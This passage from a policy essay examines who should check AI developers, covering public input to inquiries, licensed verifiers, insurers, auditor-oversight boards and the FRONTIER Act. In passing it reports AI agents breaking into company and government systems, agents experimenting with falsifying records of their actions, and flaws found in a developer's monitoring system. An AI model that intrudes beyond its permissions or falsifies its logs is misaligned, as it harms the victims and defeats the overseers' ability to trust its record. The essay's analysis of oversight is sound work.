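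Defenders can answer that the parties watch each other. The airline would rather blame a faulty engine, the engine maker would rather blame poor maintenance, and the pilots' union will challenge anyone who blames the crew. This is much like having opposing sides search for evidence under a neutral body. It works less well for a fault that all the parties would rather not discuss, such as a safety standard that is too low but expensive to raise, because the passengers who would want it discussed have no part in the inquiry.

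### Hugging Face as a victim and a witness

Hugging Face would probably qualify as a party under the NTSB's rules, because the attack took place on its systems and its engineers understand them. But OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood on the questions, which did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or planned changes. Hugging Face had good reason to ask about both, since it had just suffered a break-in.

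A larger role for Hugging Face could also have made the findings more reliable. Some of the agents had experimented with falsifying records of their actions, but Hugging Face's logs are a second record that an agent would have had to alter separately. Its engineers could have helped METR compare those logs with OpenAI's transcripts.

Hugging Face also had an interest in the findings, and might have preferred a report that emphasized the agents' skill and said little about its own security weaknesses. The NTSB's division of labour suits this situation because both companies could help establish the facts, but neither would help draw the conclusions. Unlike METR, though, the NTSB doesn't need an invitation from the company it is investigating.

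### The hearing in Sydney

The Australian public had representatives in parliament. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence has 12 members from Labor, the Liberals and the independents, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. It questioned Kwon in Sydney on 6 October 2026. Sam Altman had declined to appear.

Kwon apologised and said OpenAI should have told the people affected much sooner. He said the company had first wanted to learn more of the facts, and that its staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. He promised that in future it would notify victims even if it didn't yet fully understand what had happened. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had reached data on at least five federal and state government websites. An assessor with a narrow contract might have learned all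 this, but the public would not have seen a senior executive explain it to elected politicians.

The hearing was much less useful for checking facts. Kwon said OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases in Australia. Both statements may well be true, but politicians can't verify them by asking more questions. The committee's advice reflects this. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that within a week the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. Its final report called for evaluators with "employee-like access", according to the law firm Piper Alderman's summary, *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

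Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee heard from industry, unions, researchers and "everyday Australians". Darcie Newland, who works on gender-based violence at the Working with Women Alliance, complained in The Point's *AI Select Committee* that the committee's questions ignored harms that are already happening, such as the use of AI to make sexual images from ordinary photographs. She speaks for an advocacy group and wrote before the hearings were over, but her criticism shows why access to a hearing isn't enough for people who experience harms the questions leave out. They also need some influence over what the hearing is about.

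An elected committee may not be independent either. Independent senator David Pocock objected that an adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up the committee's October letter before it went to the prime minister. According to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), the adviser's comments included several suggestions and the word "fine" beside some passages. The committee's chair and co-chair insisted that the committee was working independently.

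The government also ran its own rapid review of the break-in, which Services Australia helped to conduct. The agency knew its own systems best, but it was also involved in the events under review. It had taken almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's e-mail, and the prime minister's office heard about the break-in only after nine days. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not release its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Australians therefore can't see whether the review criticised Services Australia.

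Services Australia's interests differed from the public's in another way. Its head of cybersecurity told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the break-in unless both sides agreed. He may have wanted time to repair the portal, which would be a good reason. But such an arrangement would also have let the agency and OpenAI keep the break-in quiet. The e-mails became public in November because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

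A victim's choices can determine whether some inquiries happen. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Members of the public as testers

Developers can also let ordinary people test a model before anything goes wrong. A Freedom to Tinker blog post about a 2024 workshop argues that outside evaluators bring perspectives that better reflect how people use AI. Victoria Westerhoff, who leads an AI red team at Microsoft, told the workshop that testing needs diverse teams. But outside specialists can still lack the experience of the people affected. Five biologists from another organisation add independence and skill but may know no more than the developer's staff about how a chatbot treats a teenager who writes in Vietnamese.

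*Red-Teaming and Public Involvement in AI Evaluation*, a review of three recent papers, describes what people affected by AI systems can add to an evaluation and the burdens they can face in taking part. Gillespie (2026) argues that in-house red-teamers tend to have similar backgrounds and lack the range of languages and cultures needed to find harms that matter to other groups. Matias (2025) argues that people's experience of a system improves the science, from deciding whether a question is really open to measuring harm and interpreting the results. His examples include a reanalysis of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, an algorithm that helps an American county decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and a relabelling of complaints against the Chicago police. In both cases, people who knew the community found failures that a standard accuracy score or a single label per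 complaint had obscured.

These examples are persuasive for systems that make decisions about people who can see the results. They don't show that the public could have found the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system, which took two specialists three weeks on site to find.

The third paper, based on interviews and observation at public red-teaming events, found that participants bring different perspectives, but the organisers' framing limits what they can call a harm. If an event gives points only for making a model reveal a password, a participant who notices the model insulting disabled people has nowhere to report it. A developer could hold such an event and truthfully say that the public had tested its model, even though the developer had decided which problems people could report.

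Gillespie also warns that volunteer events can exploit the unpaid work of people from marginalised groups. Red-teamers may spend hours reading abusive text or pretending to be abusers, which can cause lasting distress. If their experience is valuable evidence, the developer or the assessor should pay them for it, as they would pay a virologist.

### Delay, leaks and lobbying

Wide participation doesn't necessarily make an inquiry slow, though delay is a usual objection to it, along with leaked secrets and lobbying. The Australian committee began in August, sent its first advice six days after questioning OpenAI, and finished in November. METR and Redwood spent four weeks on a single attack. But the committee moved quickly partly because it didn't try to reconstruct what the agents had done. Its final report has 46 recommendations, on subjects from copyright to the power supply of data centres,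 and doesn't go very deep on the break-in. For a test before a release, when assessors may get five days, even a short consultation would be impractical.

Leaks are a real danger, and the NTSB has punished companies for them. In 2018 it removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in California for releasing information too early, although Tesla said it had already withdrawn. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company told journalists about an inquiry into a panel that blew out of one of its aircraft. In both cases the manufacturer broke the rules, so excluding victims would not have prevented the leak. The threat of such a penalty works against a company that wants to stay in the inquiry, but it would do little to deter someone who had already copied instructions for making a pathogen, so such material should go to very few people.

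The developer has more reason to lobby than anyone and already takes part in the inquiry. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian committee in writing that changes to copyright law would be needed to encourage AI training in the country. Annabelle Herd, who heads the Australian Recording Industry Association, told it that artists would be "roadkill" in the rush to a deal. Both sides were lobbying, and the committee was better off for hearing both, but copyright took up time it could have spent on the break-in. A narrower brief would have saved some of that time without excluding anyone who knew about the break-in.

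### Cheaper ways to take part

An inquiry can admit one representative for each affected group. A company that was attacked could be represented by one of its engineers, and users by a consumer organisation that takes no money from AI companies. The developer shouldn't choose the representatives, and the inquiry should pay those who can't afford to take part unpaid.

British courts handle secret evidence by using special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see material that the person they act for may not. An AI inquiry could appoint someone similar for the victims or the public. The serious drawback is that once an advocate has seen the secrets, the rules largely prevent further discussion with the person affected. An advocate for Hugging Face might then read a transcript without being able to ask Hugging Face's engineers what it meant. The inquiry could reduce this problem by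 letting the advocate collect technical questions and background from the engineers before seeing the secret material.

Letting people comment on an investigation's scope would be even less of a burden. Before the investigation, the assessor would publish its draft questions and give anyone a week to propose others, while it began collecting records it would need anyway. Someone at Hugging Face could have asked why the questions didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards. For routine tests before a release, assessors could consult people once a year about what every test should cover, without delaying any test.

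Finally, the inquiry should publish its reasons for refusing a question or rejecting a comment. OpenAI did this for some of its assessors' recommendations on gpt-oss, so it is a reasonable thing to ask. If hundreds of people make the same point, one answer is enough. The students in the 1990 experiment felt better treated even when they gave their opinion too late to matter, so participants' satisfaction is poor evidence that anyone listened. Published reasons let people see which questions the inquiry added because someone asked, and challenge a refusal that makes no sense.

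## Who should appoint and supervise the checkers

An inquiry is more likely to publish its reasons for refusing a question if someone can make it. Today the developer usually has the most power over its checkers.

There are four main options. A government institute can do the checking. Government-licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), can compete for developers' business. Insurers can check the developers whose accidents they would have to pay for. Or a public board can supervise private checkers, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of American listed companies.

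| Checker | Who selects it | Who pays | What it can compel | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit invited by the developer | The developer | Donors or the developer | Nothing beyond its contract | Its donors and readers |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Whatever the law allows, which is very little so far | Ministers, legislators and courts |
| Licensed IVO | Usually the developer, from a list | Usually the developer | Access to records and staff, if the law requires it | The licensing authority |
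| Insurer | The developer | The developer, through its premiums | Access, as a condition of cover | Its shareholders and insurance regulators |
| Private auditor under a public board | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Access, if the law requires it | The board, which re-examines its work |

The developer picks the checker in every row except the government institute's. A public authority could assign IVOs or auditors instead, but most current proposals leave the choice to the developer.

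### Government institutes

A government institute comes closest to being impartial, because the developer doesn't choose or pay it. Legislators can give it the power to demand records from a company that refuses to cooperate, and it may learn from intelligence agencies who is trying to build dangerous weapons. Voters can also remove the politicians in charge of it, but they can't remove the donors who fund a private evaluator such as METR.

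The American institute, CAISI, still depends on developers' consent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law that would have given CAISI a legal basis, oversight of the largest developers and $300 million over three years. In July they introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would instead give the oversight to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint.

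That choice shows why people doubt that governments are neutral. The Commerce Department has presented CAISI's tests of DeepSeek as a victory for American AI. President Trump believes the AI industry is critical to global competition and drives the stock market, and he has encouraged it to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions. Nobody has established that they did. But an official who answers to this department could treat OpenAI and Anthropic equally and still be reluctant to find that either should slow down.

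A government that uses AI in its armed forces and wants its own companies to outcompete foreign ones has a stake in what the institute finds. Legislators could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the head of the institute a fixed term, funding the institute from a levy on developers at a rate set in law, and requiring it to publish its findings, but they can't remove the conflict entirely.

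Governments take a long time to write rules, and they struggle to match the salaries of the companies they oversee. But public employees can test models quickly when they get access, as CAISI and its British counterpart have done before release, on the developers' own schedules. Passing a law that guarantees this access takes longer.

### Verifiers who compete for developers

Supporters of independent verification organizations (IVOs) want the government to keep its authority but leave the technical work to private bodies. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, calls her version *regulatory markets*. The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, has proposed a similar scheme called private governance. The nonprofit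 Fathom has turned his proposal into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary version, in which companies that choose to be verified gain a trusted signal and more legal certainty.

The argument for this division of labour is that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do and any test they write into law will soon be out of date, while competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. For this reason, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing IVOs instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law.

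In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) draw on the summer's incidents, pointing out that Anthropic's models had broken into three companies months before anyone noticed, and that the public found out only because Anthropic said so. They also think a guaranteed market would draw engineers and security researchers into verification, so that less of the expertise would sit inside the developers. This is plausible, and a guaranteed market addresses the shortage of competent checkers better than a voluntary scheme. Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, both advocate this model of verification, though Fathom says it takes no money from corporations.

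If developers are the customers, verifiers can compete for business by being cheaper, faster or more expert, but also by being easier to satisfy. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, calls this a key design flaw in the current proposals, because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them.

If developers choose their own verifiers, a single lenient one could let many false claims through. Take the earlier example of 800 true and 200 false claims, and suppose there are ten licensed verifiers. Nine are strict and pass 10% of the false claims they see, while the tenth passes 60%. If a public body assigns claims at random, the verifiers pass 15% of false claims on average, or 30 of the 200. If developers choose, and those with false claims all go to the tenth verifier, it passes 120, as many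 as if all ten had been lenient.

Reputation is the usual answer to the concern that developers will choose lenient verifiers. A developer that wants to impress customers has reason to hire a strict verifier, provided the customers know which ones are strict. This works better when verification is voluntary and useful only as a signal. When the law requires verification, or a certificate helps in court, a developer may want the most lenient licensed verifier. A pilot in Connecticut will soon provide some evidence on this. AI Frontiers reports that the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in the pilot, which will last several years, and that their certificates will help companies in court without fully shielding them. Virginia is studying the model.

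### What an IVO would do under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed attempt to make IVOs work, and its drafters anticipated some of these problems. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer counts as "very large" if, over the past 36 months, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Each very large developer would have to retain a licensed IVO to judge continuously whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, including for models it uses only internally.

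The IVO could see unredacted records and systems and talk to staff. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The developer would have 14 days after a report to say what it would fix, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether those fixes were enough. If the IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

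Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time. This improves on the arrangement for the Hugging Face investigation, in which METR and Redwood edited their report's emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. An IVO could still soften a report out of concern for its next contract, but the developer would have no formal chance to ask for changes before officials read it.

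A developer that disliked a report could hire a different IVO for the next one, because the bill's verification rules set no minimum term. The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry but leaves the details of conflicts of interest to later regulations. Much will depend on those regulations, because an IVO that earned all its income from a handful of very large developers would have trouble meeting any strict standard of independence.

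The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Fathom (2026) praises this power because it holds verifiers to account for results. But if only disasters reveal those results, they may come too late. Suppose a strict IVO has a 1% chance each year of a serious failure in a model it has verified, and a lenient one has a 3% chance. After five years, 95% of strict IVOs and 86% of lenient ones would still have a clean record, so an official looking only at disasters could hardly tell them apart.

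The under secretary therefore needs to check the work before anything goes wrong. The bill lets the under secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This clause is much like the back-checks in Gujarat and may be the bill's most valuable. But Gujarat's back-checks were routine, while the bill makes the extra assessments optional, so an under secretary who was short of money or friendly to the industry might never order one.

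The rules on lawsuits also weaken an IVO's incentive to be careful. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. IVOs need some protection, since few organisations would otherwise agree to verify a model that might cause billions of dollars in damage, but under these rules a careless IVO would risk little except losing its licence.

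Oddly, the bill calls a model's protections acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion and had a 10% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so on a literal reading the model passes. The benefits might also go to quite different people from those who suffer the damage. An IVO would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, probably starting from the developer's own forecasts.

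The bill is also weak when an IVO finds a serious fault that isn't about to cause a catastrophe. The developer has to explain what it will do, and an unsatisfactory answer would go on record with the government. Later regulations may make some corrections compulsory. Fathom is right to want the government to have more tools for closing gaps early, because an honest verifier is of limited use if the developer can read the report and leave the fault unfixed.

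### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers proposes to replace the verifier's incentive by making developers buy liability insurance. Unlike an IVO, which keeps its fee even when it is wrong about a model, an insurer has to pay for the damage. Developers could still shop around, but an insurer that won customers by overlooking risks would lose money on them. Insurers would therefore have good reason to demand records, send in testers and charge more to developers that refused.

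This works well for accidents that an insurer can afford. Suppose a developer's agents have a 5% chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage to other companies, and an insurer covers all of it. The insurer would pay an average of $100 million a year. A monitoring programme that costs $20 million and halves the risk would save the insurer $50 million, so it will insist on the programme or pay for it.

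Suppose the developer's model also has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe that does $500 billion in damage, and the insurer covers only the first $10 billion.

| | Ordinary accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 5% | 1% |
| Damage | $2 billion | $500 billion |
| Average annual damage to society | $100 million | $5 billion |
| Average annual cost to the insurer | $100 million | $100 million |
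| Saving to society from halving the risk | $50 million | $2.5 billion |
| Saving to the insurer from halving the risk | $50 million | $50 million |

A safeguard that halved the risk of catastrophe for $300 million a year would be well worth the money for society but not for the insurer. Because the insurer's payouts are limited, the two risks cost it the same, although one is 50 times as bad. Raising the limit helps, but in this example the insurer would need to cover $60 billion before the safeguard paid for itself. Promising to cover more than the insurer owns wouldn't solve the problem, because it would go bankrupt and leave the rest unpaid.

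Liability law limits the incentive further. An insurer pays only when somebody can prove that the developer is responsible, and after a pandemic it might be impossible to show which model, if any, had helped design the virus. After human extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim. Insurers also have little experience because the worst events haven't happened. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers currently have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic AI risks on which to base a price, and that they would need verification first.

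The state could cover losses above the private limit and charge developers for that cover. America's nuclear industry has a related arrangement under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, in which each operator buys private insurance and all of them contribute if one has an accident whose damages exceed it. For AI, the state would have to decide how much to charge each developer for cover against a disaster that has never occurred. It would need its own experts to estimate the risk, so insurance would not replace a public body for losses this large.

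Insurance could still improve how verifiers are chosen. An insurer, rather than the developer, could select and pay the IVO, since the insurer loses money if the IVO misses something. The insurer might want to exaggerate the danger to justify a higher premium, but the developer could then take the same report to a competing insurer. This would work well for break-ins, fraud and faulty agents. For biological weapons, someone whose concern isn't capped by how much money they could lose would have to choose the verifier.

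### An auditor of auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee audit firms, offers a model for supervising private checkers. The securities regulator appoints its members. Listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees, so audit firms can't threaten to cut its funding. Its inspectors examine the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, reviewing selected audits to see whether the evidence justified the opinion. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

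An AI equivalent of the PCAOB would re-examine the files behind an assessment, interview the people who did it, repeat some tests and perhaps plant flaws for assessors to find. It might be more thorough than the PCAOB because it would have far fewer reports to check. If six developers counted as very large and each received two reports a year, inspectors could look at part of all 12 routine reports, whereas the PCAOB can only sample the thousands of company audits.

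Supervising auditors doesn't remove their incentive to please developers if developers still choose them. Gujarat's regulator already supervised its pollution auditors, but false reports fell only when a reform also stopped plants from choosing and paying them. An AI board could do the same by collecting fees from developers and assigning the auditors itself. Developers would complain about having to admit people they hadn't picked, so the board could allow them a limited number of objections to auditors who worked for a rival or had poor security.

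The board would need supervision too, especially since its inspectors would come from the same small field as the assessors. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are from the industry. The office works for the legislature and the under secretary works for the executive, so they would be less likely to share reasons for keeping quiet. Supervision would be stronger if the office also examined how often the under secretary had ordered second assessments, and the results.

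### What the law requires in December 2026

California is the only state so far to have passed a law specifically to designate IVOs that isn't limited to a pilot. Governor Newsom signed the law, SB 813, on 9 September. AI Frontiers says the bill failed, but it describes a different version, which would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire an IVO to develop or run an AI system. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs, with advice from working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

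A developer may pay its IVO at market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. IVOs will report each year on their methods and funding, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish an IVO's findings about a particular model. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case. This rule is much safer than the legal shield in the earlier version, under which victims could have lost their claims because a developer had found a lenient verifier.

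Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits the law covers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft also barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the official summary of the final law doesn't mention this restriction. The audited company receives the audit report.

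Neither law requires developers to be audited, but both help build a profession of auditors that a later law could rely on. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that more rules were likely to follow.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override it. The bill would ban new state rules for auditing and incident reporting, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the Illinois statute among the state laws the ban is aimed at. Developers would then face one set of rules instead of several, but Congress could replace a state audit with something weaker.

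The European Union relies on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have independent outside evaluators assess models that could pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help increase the supply. The developer chooses the evaluator, though the AI Act also lets the European Commission appoint its own experts to evaluate a model.

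The White House accord of September 2026 requires the least. Signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, it provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. AP calls it voluntary and mentions no public body that would choose the auditors and no duty to publish their findings. A company could therefore comply by hiring the auditor it expected to be most lenient. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all leading developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

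| Measure | Is an outside check compulsory? | Who chooses the checker | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Yes, for very large developers, if it passes | The developer, from licensed IVOs | A summary and a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Yes, for large developers, if it passes | The developer | A summary and a redacted report |
| SB 813 (California) | No | The developer | The IVO's methods and funding, possibly redacted |
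| AB 1405 (California) | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | The developer | The register of auditors |
| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | The developer | A summary of the developer's report, where needed to assess or reduce risks |
| White House accord | No | The company | No publication duty reported |

The compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act is narrower than the IVO's assessment. Once a year, an auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, leaving the IVO to judge whether the framework was good enough. The audit applies to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. The bill bans financial ties between the developer and this auditor, except a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The developer would make any redactions to both kinds of report and have to explain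 them. The Justice Department or a participating state attorney general could ask the under secretary to review redactions to an IVO's report that seemed too broad. The bill doesn't give the IVO the same right, although the IVO would know best what the public was missing.

None of this is law yet. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict, so it would probably preserve any Illinois audit that demanded more than the federal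 one. It would also require audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

The law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest in safety rules from both parties but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Trump would still have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. Even if it became law at the end of January 2027, the under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If officials took the full 180 days and issued that licence the day they finished the rules, the duty to hire an IVO would begin in late July 2028.
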